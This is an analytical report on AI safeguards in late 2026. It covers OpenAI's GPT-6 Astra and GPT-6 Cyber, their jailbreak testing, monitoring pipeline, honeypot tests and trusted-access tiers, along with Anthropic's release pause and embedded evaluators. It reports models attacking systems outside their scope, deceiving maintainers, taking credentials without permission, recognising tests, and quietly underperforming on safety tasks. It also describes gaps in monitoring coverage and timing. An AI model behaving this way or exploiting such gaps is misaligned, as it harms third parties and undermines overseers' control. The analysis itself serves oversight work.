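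The test covered the model alone, without the classifiers that customers' requests also pass through. Roughly one prompt in twelve still worked. The test had five categories, including biology and violence, and Astra did worst on cyber, the only area in which OpenAI had rated it Critical. Refusals alone wouldn't be enough, because an attacker can keep trying.

OpenAI kept the layered classifiers it had used for GPT-5.6. In offline tests, the model that makes the final blocking decision performed about as well as it had with GPT-5.5. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can now switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most dual-use security work. It also checks more of these users' activity across conversations.

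Before the release, OpenAI's automated red-teaming found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits. The company added protections against them and continued testing. Four outside firms, which the system card doesn't name, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which were that it unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model able to do the work. These criteria are a reasonable way to set priorities, but the result doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

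OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security, and that it expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted. Defenders also had to wait for the model's strongest abilities, which OpenAI gave first to a small group of testers and planned to offer more widely through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported this limit two days before the launch.

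### Monitoring what the model does

To catch misaligned actions, OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and its use of tools. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone inside the company ran Astra with tools, not only in training and tests. The internal system has several stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and flag anything suspicious.
2. Larger automated investigators examine the flagged activity, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the order in which they happened.
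3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system's finding a concern.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert falls under the rule that OpenAI adopted after the July incident, which gives staff 30 minutes to establish that it is false or else pause the activity.

If both half-hour periods run to their limit, an agent could keep working for an hour after the first warning sign. That is much better than in July, when OpenAI took days to connect its agents with the attack, but thousands of agents running together could still do a lot in an hour.

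OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This figure is for internal use and varies widely between tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions only a "significant compute cost" for the similar system that monitors customers' use of tools. A developer with less computing power or lower profit margins would be strongly tempted to monitor less.

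The customer system runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance. It can pause or end a conversation only after it detects a problem, so some harm could occur first. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, a user can sometimes review what happened and let the task continue. The system doesn't cover one of the interfaces developers use to connect their own software, and it can't automatically pause some of the requests it does monitor.

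### The honeypot test

OpenAI says that the main protection has to be the model's own alignment, with monitoring as a backup. Part of its evidence comes from a test based on the July incident. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the benchmark its agents had been working on when they attacked Hugging Face, and planted a second copy of what the model had to retrieve in a neighbouring system that a well-behaved model should leave alone. Reaching this trap, known as a honeypot, took about as much skill as some of the benchmark's easier tasks.

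Sol attacked the honeypot in 56% of the tests, according to the 1 September announcement (55.4% in the system card), while Astra never attacked it. Astra solved the assigned task properly in 1.3% of cases, so in nearly all tests it failed the task and did not cheat. In a slightly updated run later that month, Sol attacked the honeypot in 59.6% of tests and Astra again in none.

Both models ran at maximum reasoning effort and without the cyber safeguards that customers get, so Sol's rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The test included only two kinds of planted system and only extremely difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI wrote the test after the incident and says it did not train Astra on traps of this kind, although it did penalise cheating in other tasks. Astra often reasoned about whether the task was meant to be impossible, and a model may behave better when it identifies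 a possible test than it would in real work. OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits on 9 September, six days after the release.

Astra scored zero on some tests, but in simulated office work it tried to get around a barrier in 19% of cases, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned and 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, Astra took a credential from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, but less often for most other problems.

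### When outsiders tested its behaviour

Before the release, the UK institute ran a different simulation, with less reassuring results. The institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could not do real damage, and Astra's cyber classifiers were turned off. Astra sometimes attacked simulated open-source projects unrelated to its task, and in some cases it deceived their maintainers.

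It did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. The system card includes these figures but doesn't compare Astra with earlier models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that Astra took such actions more often than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

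This makes it hard to accept, without qualification, OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. The honeypot test also concerned a limit that nobody had spelled out, and Astra behaved perfectly in that test but not in the institute's simulation. The difference between 12% and 0.4% suggests that clear instructions help a great deal. OpenAI can include such instructions in its own tests, but many customers won't think to include them.

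Astra often considered that the institute's scenario might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only because it had recognized the scenario as fake, the result would be much less worrying. But the institute notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real actions outside their task. The institute was running further experiments to find out how much the belief that a scenario is fake affects what Astra does.

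The same uncertainty makes good results harder to trust. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs in one test, against 36% for Sol. But at a high reasoning setting, 41% of Astra's samples mentioned that it might be undergoing a test, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo therefore doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

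### What weaker monitoring means for the release

The system card reports that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. This weakens the backup protection while the evidence for the main one is mixed. If a model recognises tests, OpenAI has to rely more on watching it in ordinary use, but the company can learn less about why the model acts as it does when its reasoning is harder to monitor.

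Monitoring still helps considerably against the harms that led to the Critical rating, because a large unauthorised break-in involves many visible actions and OpenAI's monitors check those as well as the model's reasoning. Subtler failures are harder to catch, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest mistake. In November, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Astra had underperformed on some safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it.

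OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned. It has not said where the limit is, so the next model could be even harder to monitor and OpenAI could still say it had kept its promise.

### Can a developer judge this alone?

The system card summarizes the longer internal report that OpenAI used in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI leaves some details out of this public summary because they could help attackers, which is a legitimate reason.

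A developer also has advantages in judging its own model. OpenAI's red-teamers could read Astra's full reasoning and the private rules behind the classifiers, so they could find weaknesses outsiders might miss. OpenAI also published much of the evidence against itself, including the decline in monitoring and the UK institute's attack simulation, which it would have left out if it had wanted only to reassure customers.

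But OpenAI's rating of Astra deserves more trust than its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. The Critical rating delayed the company's work and added to its costs, whereas the judgment about the safeguards allowed it to start selling the model. OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient, while by its own account it was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming. It released Astra two days later.

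Irregular measured what Astra could do, and the UK institute ran a simulation to measure what Astra would try with Astra's classifiers off. Neither test showed how well the complete set of safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker. The four red-teaming firms did test the safeguards, but the public has only OpenAI's short summary of their findings. The institute ran out of time to test how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent.

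Some US lawmakers want the government to have more power over AI. An article on Rep. Lieu's official website discusses OpenAI's August announcement alongside his AI Kill Switch Act. Even with the bill's shutdown power, officials would have no standard for deciding whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release.

OpenAI could address much of this without publishing anything useful to attackers. Before testing the next Critical model, it could state how much expert effort a serious jailbreak should require and what share of dangerous actions its monitors must catch. An outside reviewer, bound to secrecy, could read the full safeguards report and publish a conclusion. OpenAI's leaders could still overrule the reviewer, but only publicly. Reviewers can be wrong too, and a threshold set in advance may turn out to measure the wrong thing.

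## GPT-6 Cyber and access for verified defenders

On 5 November 2026, two months after releasing Astra to the public, OpenAI launched a version of it for security specialists. The company trained GPT-6 Cyber to find vulnerabilities, confirm that attackers could exploit them and develop fixes, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The model has the same Critical rating as Astra, and at first OpenAI offered it only to a few approved organisations. Astra usually refuses requests for exploits from customers without special approval.

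### From a pilot to Blue and Red

OpenAI began sorting users this way in February, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model at cybersecurity at the time. It strengthened the safeguards for everyone and started a pilot programme for defenders (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, it expanded the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant that refuses less security work, according to TestingCatalog. In June, it gave an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners while discussing the model's abilities with the US government (CyberMaterial).

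In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from all the frontier models.

Blue removed the classifiers' blocks for GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the refusals the model had learned in training. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less.

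OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared how often the models answered a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, so Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work. GPT-5.5-Cyber answered 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. A similar figure for the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for would be a better measure of its value, but the announcement didn't include one.

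The table shows the arrangements at the end of November, mostly as OpenAI describes them on its help pages.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any customer | Approved adults, businesses and governments | Approved organisations, and individuals only by exception |
| Intended work | Reviewing and patching code, planning for likely threats | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Advanced security assessments and vulnerability research |
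| General models with fewer refusals | None | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models | The same models, plus Astra and its later versions |
| Specialised models | None | None | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |
| What stays blocked | Most exploit development | Most exploit development, and Astra keeps its standard safeguards | Requests that look abusive, high-risk or too ambiguous |

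### Getting access and losing it

Individuals need a paid plan and must pass an identity check that includes showing a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also protect their account with a physical security key. For companies, an administrator must apply, and OpenAI may ask about the company's security work and how it plans to use the models. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could do for security more widely. Signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

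After approval, an organisation's owner must still enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects before the models respond differently. Users of the coding product Codex must also switch it on. Users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers. To enforce these rules, OpenAI relies on monitoring and on users' legal statements about what they will do.

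Daybreak approval doesn't entitle a customer to zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store the customer's requests. Customers with that arrangement must set up an extra safety-processing feature before using GPT-6 Cyber. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from approved network addresses.

If an individual turns off the required account security or no longer has a qualifying key registered, OpenAI can withdraw Daybreak access and return the account to the standard level. The user must then verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. This makes it harder to get past the checks by persuading or deceiving staff, but it leaves legitimate researchers with little recourse after a mistake.

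### What the specialised model adds

In a post on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시*, Park (2026) collects the results from OpenAI's launch post and system card. The table gives success rates for four of the tests. "Approved" means Astra with the reduced refusals that come with Red.

| Test | Astra, standard | Astra, approved | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym: exploit a specified flaw | 0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
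| Internal ExploitBench: exploit recent browser flaws | 0% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| Web penetration test: find flaws without the source code | 0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| RemoteExploitBench: attack applications on another machine through known flaws | 0% | 0% | 94.7% |

The 51% improvement OpenAI advertised on ExploitGym is relative to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which scored 32.1%. Approved Astra already scored much higher, so most of the gain came from the newer underlying model. Park calculates that the specialised training added between 2 and 8 percentage points on most tests. The much larger differences on the other tests came from refusals. Astra refused every RemoteExploitBench task even with Red approval, which is the clearest reason for OpenAI to offer a separate model.

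Irregular, the security company that had tested Astra, found GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable to it, but better at long tasks with many steps. On Irregular's set of attacks on real software and devices, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96. This doesn't fit well with OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber work even when Astra doesn't refuse. GPT-6 Cyber has still been useful outside tests. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the model found 81 unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity in an early search of Firefox, and that Mozilla has fixed many of them.

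### How often it stays within scope

Security testers agree in advance on the scope of a test, meaning which systems they will attack. In July, OpenAI's agents went far outside their scope. The company therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only authorised targets, follow limits on its actions and report its results accurately.

To measure this, OpenAI used ExploitGym Honeypot, a test similar to the one it had given Astra before release. The services around the target are deliberately easy to break into, and a run counts as a violation if the model attacks any of them. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Riley reports that OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber with the instructions in place.

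The drop from 5.51% to 0.07% is a large improvement. The zero is harder to interpret without the number of runs. If OpenAI ran the test 1,400 times with the instructions, a model that ignored them would have had more than a one-in-three chance of committing no violations. OpenAI would need more than 4,000 runs without a violation to be reasonably confident that the instructions helped.

Astra scored 0% on the same test, so the specialised model behaved no better than the general one. Yet Astra had attacked unrelated projects in some of the UK institute's simulations. In discussing Astra's results, OpenAI cautioned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

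The honeypot test also measures only whether the model stays within the limits it has been given, so it doesn't address dishonest users. A criminal could describe a victim's network as an authorised target, and a model that always followed its instructions would then carry out the attack unless its remaining refusals or OpenAI's monitoring stopped it. Training a model to stay within its limits reduces misaligned action but does little to prevent misuse, so OpenAI still needs to know who its users are.

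### When the safeguards blocked a victim

Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is the best-documented case of safeguards hindering a defender. Its staff wanted a model to read the logs, which meant submitting large amounts of the attacker's real commands and exploit code. The commercial models they tried blocked these requests. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which it said had "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026).

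Anthropic's categories, published earlier that month, list analysing logs and taking malware apart as benign work that its classifiers should allow, so many of the refusals were probably false positives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) attributes the refusals to the providers' inability to distinguish launching an attack from responding to one.

The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says this also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company. According to SC Media, Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". Hugging Face still finished the analysis within hours, so the refusals may not have hindered it much. A hospital or small business without the staff and hardware to run a large model could have been unable to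 continue.

Trusted access would solve part of this problem. OpenAI says its programme already covered malware analysis in June, and Blue now lists incident response. But OpenAI reviews applications before granting access, so a company needs to apply before anyone attacks it. OpenAI's approval also doesn't stop Anthropic's models from refusing, and a company that uses a hosted model still has to send its evidence to someone else's servers.

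### How many defenders to let in

OpenAI argues that access should be wide because attackers will soon have similar tools and defenders have less and less time to prepare. "Democratizing cyber defense" is the first of five pillars in OpenAI's published action plan. OpenAI also argued in the GPT-5.6 system card that broad access should help defenders more than attackers, because its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It added that defenders' advantage might shrink as offensive abilities improved. The argument is therefore weaker for GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical model that OpenAI trained partly to build exploits.

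OpenAI started with so few customers because the model could also greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that if anyone could use a model that writes working exploits, misuse would begin faster than maintainers could review their code.

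Tiers are a reasonable compromise, because a defender who needs to read malware doesn't need a model that will break into a remote server. OpenAI can approve applicants more readily for Blue, where a mistaken approval does less damage, and be strict with GPT-6 Cyber. It planned to offer GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers within weeks of the launch, but at the end of November they still needed separate approval. Other developers have taken similar steps. In September, Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Anthropic introduced its own three tiers a week later.

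### Where identity checks can fail

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". The most obvious problem is a stolen account. A thief who has only the password can't sign in to an individual's Daybreak account, because signing in also requires a physical key holding a secret that can't be copied to another device. OpenAI first planned to require these keys from 1 September and later gave existing users until 1 October. The rule covers individuals, while organisations, which can get the more powerful models, go through a separate process. For GPT-6 Cyber, restricting access to approved network addresses gives some protection against stolen credentials. Neither measure would reliably stop an intruder who already controls an approved user's computer.

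Insiders are harder to guard against, since a dishonest employee of an approved company can pass every check. OpenAI lets organisations limit Daybreak to particular roles and projects, so fewer people could abuse it. But the organisation decides whom to trust, and OpenAI then depends on monitoring. The risk extends to contractors, since unauthorised users reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview in April through an outside vendor's access.

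Verification can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its process, removed Blue access from the affected individual accounts and told those users to reapply. It apologised but did not disclose how many accounts were involved or whether anyone had misused them. Some users may have had access without a valid check, while others were presumably legitimate defenders who lost their tools because of the fault.

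Strict checks also exclude people who need help. O'Shei objects that large companies can afford this vetted access, but the open-source projects they depend on cannot. Independent maintainers then receive reports of flaws that other people's AI tools find. OpenAI has answered part of this criticism. Individuals can apply for Blue, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* offers subsidised access to open-source maintainers, nonprofits and operators of critical infrastructure, though it guarantees neither funding nor access. Companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike can also use the models on their customers' behalf, which OpenAI says can include finding flaws, responding to incidents and making repairs.

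These options help a small organisation that mainly needs someone to find and fix its flaws. They do less for an independent researcher who builds exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, because individuals can't apply for Red. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals.

Defenders in some countries may be unable to get access, because Daybreak isn't available in every region and OpenAI says it can't approve accounts where it is unavailable. *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in July the company was also restricting access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions. OpenAI says it may add regions later. Until then, a hospital's security team in an excluded country can't use Blue to respond to an intrusion, even if it can prove its identity.

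## Anthropic's pause on general releases and the evaluators inside the labs

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also announced that Anthropic would start training its next generation of models at least six weeks late, and he asked for a law to slow down the whole industry. Some news reports confused the two delays. For example, the headline of Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) mentions a release, but the six-week delay applies to training.

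### How Anthropic came to slow down

Anthropic had already paused training of unreleased models for several weeks during the summer after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The models had been running without their usual cyber safeguards as part of tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and stopped developing new product features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

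Anthropic also raised its rating for misaligned action in its August Risk Report. The next month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

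In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a call for something similar. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. It said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's second essay. Within weeks of the essay, the company also said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

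In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises a delay when no competitor is close behind. That promise probably didn't apply, since Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He describes the November measures as voluntary and unilateral.

### What each measure covers and when it ends

The table lists the measures separately, using Amodei's statements as reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Constantin, Nolan and Johnson, 2026).

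| Measure | What Anthropic has said about ending it |
|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models | When the misuse classifiers reach the standard Anthropic believes more capable models require |
| Pretraining of the next generation moved from November to January | January at the earliest, and later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Dozens of technical staff moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 others following | No end date for the first group, which moved indefinitely |
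| No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training | After 14 days for each model, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wants to use the delay to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was not caused by a security incident or credible concern about one. The transferred staff include several of Anthropic's most senior leaders in capabilities research.

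Anthropic itself decides whether it has met each condition. The 14-day wait is the easiest to check, at least for someone inside the company, because its length is fixed. The condition for resuming general releases is much vaguer. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, but he named no test result that outsiders could look for. Anthropic could have named one, as it did in February when it set itself a dated goal for finding jailbreaks.

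Anthropic paused general releases even though Fable 5's filters had done well in FAR.AI's comparison in July, which makes the pause a stronger step than it might seem. Anthropic reasoned that filters good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable successor, and it accepted delays to some launches.

### Models that only the staff can use

A pause on general releases doesn't stop Anthropic's employees from using a new model, and the July incidents and the worst behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview occurred during internal use. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise inside a company, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

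Amodei answers that Anthropic has delayed internal use as well. It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited the model's use while staff continued testing it and strengthened their monitoring and controls.

The 14-day wait is narrower. It prevents Anthropic from applying a new model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but the company could still use the model for safety research or other work. Much of that work could be valuable, but an agent that writes code on the company's machines can misbehave whatever the code is for. The wait gives testers two weeks, compared with the 24 hours they had with Mythos Preview, and the extra time will help most if they include the long, varied tasks in which that model behaved worst.

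Anthropic announced all this while losing support among people who worry about AI safety. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters.

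### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tried to calculate the effect of the measures using a model that simulates how research accelerates as AI does more of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

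| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed once by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
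| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The 2–3 day figure therefore applies only to the pretraining delay. It is small because Anthropic's other research continues. When the training run starts in January, it can use what the researchers have learned since November, which makes up for much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay.

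The wait before capabilities research has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation. If Anthropic goes through six more generations of Claude before it can no longer stop its AI, and research halts completely during each 14-day wait, the total is 84 days. Gould and Bostock get less than half of that because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

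Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85, and he argues that the company should stop whether or not its competitors do. Gould and Bostock judge Amodei by his own standard. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even the 60-day version, which Anthropic hasn't adopted, would add only about four months.

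None of these figures is precise. Lifland's are medians from wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that a company applies the wait to every small improvement in its models. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm them, because both sets of figures depend on the same model.

Amodei calls a delay of six weeks "very substantial" when the leading US companies are so close together. This is compatible with the estimate of 2–3 days, because he is talking about how the delay affects Anthropic's competitive position. The company could lose much of its lead while hardly changing when dangerous abilities arrive. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

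The delay is also meant to give Anthropic time to protect its model weights from theft. If they are much harder to steal by January, the six weeks will have been useful even if the next model arrives almost as soon as it otherwise would have. Amodei reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that there was plenty to fix, but without severity ratings, the count doesn't show how much safer the weights are.

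### METR's team at Anthropic

Outsiders can't tell from a company's announcement whether it is keeping to a 14-day wait or has good reason to end a pause. Embedded evaluators could find out, because they work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also can't show whether a company's monitors cover every use of it or how staff respond to warnings, and the risk depends on both.

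In October, Anthropic began giving such access to METR, the nonprofit whose staff had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Six METR evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

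The team's first test of these terms came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

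That is a reasonable motive, since publishing a method for automating research could speed up the race that Anthropic wants to slow down. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. The agreement does let METR disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

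### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access on 12 September, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which each organisation works within an agreed scope. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

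| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, including what it could not assess |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a later test of its monitors | Its own findings, under OpenAI's rules on redaction and delay |
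| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Its insights on the scope and quality of the tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some lessons, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can get access to source code, training data, monitoring records and unreleased versions of models, and can talk to staff. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. Apollo Research has six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site for its staff. Employees, by contrast, can notice a problem in one project and follow it into another. The warnings before the Hugging Face incident were spread across several teams, so an evaluator confined to one team might have missed the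 connection between them.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information and delay publication. Apollo Research says OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. A stricter rule covers what Apollo Research learns from conversations with employees, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's right to explain its own working conditions as an essential part of the agreement.

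The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it could also keep a well-founded warning from the public. If an employee told an evaluator about an alert that managers had ignored, and the evaluator couldn't find the records, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because the partners are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. He hopes the company will build on it to give fuller access. Apollo Research's four-month assessment will run into 2027, so METR's assessment at Anthropic is the main public result of embedded evaluation so far.

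### Who pays the evaluators

The more evidence a company redacts, the more a report's value depends on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

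Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also awkward. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standards of independence for accountants.

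Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, which answer part of the criticism by letting METR publish without a veto. METR also described the November redactions plainly, which counts in its favour. But a bank supervisor has the backing of a regulator that can punish a bank for hiding something, while METR can do little more than tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise.

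### Why the companies can't simply agree to slow down

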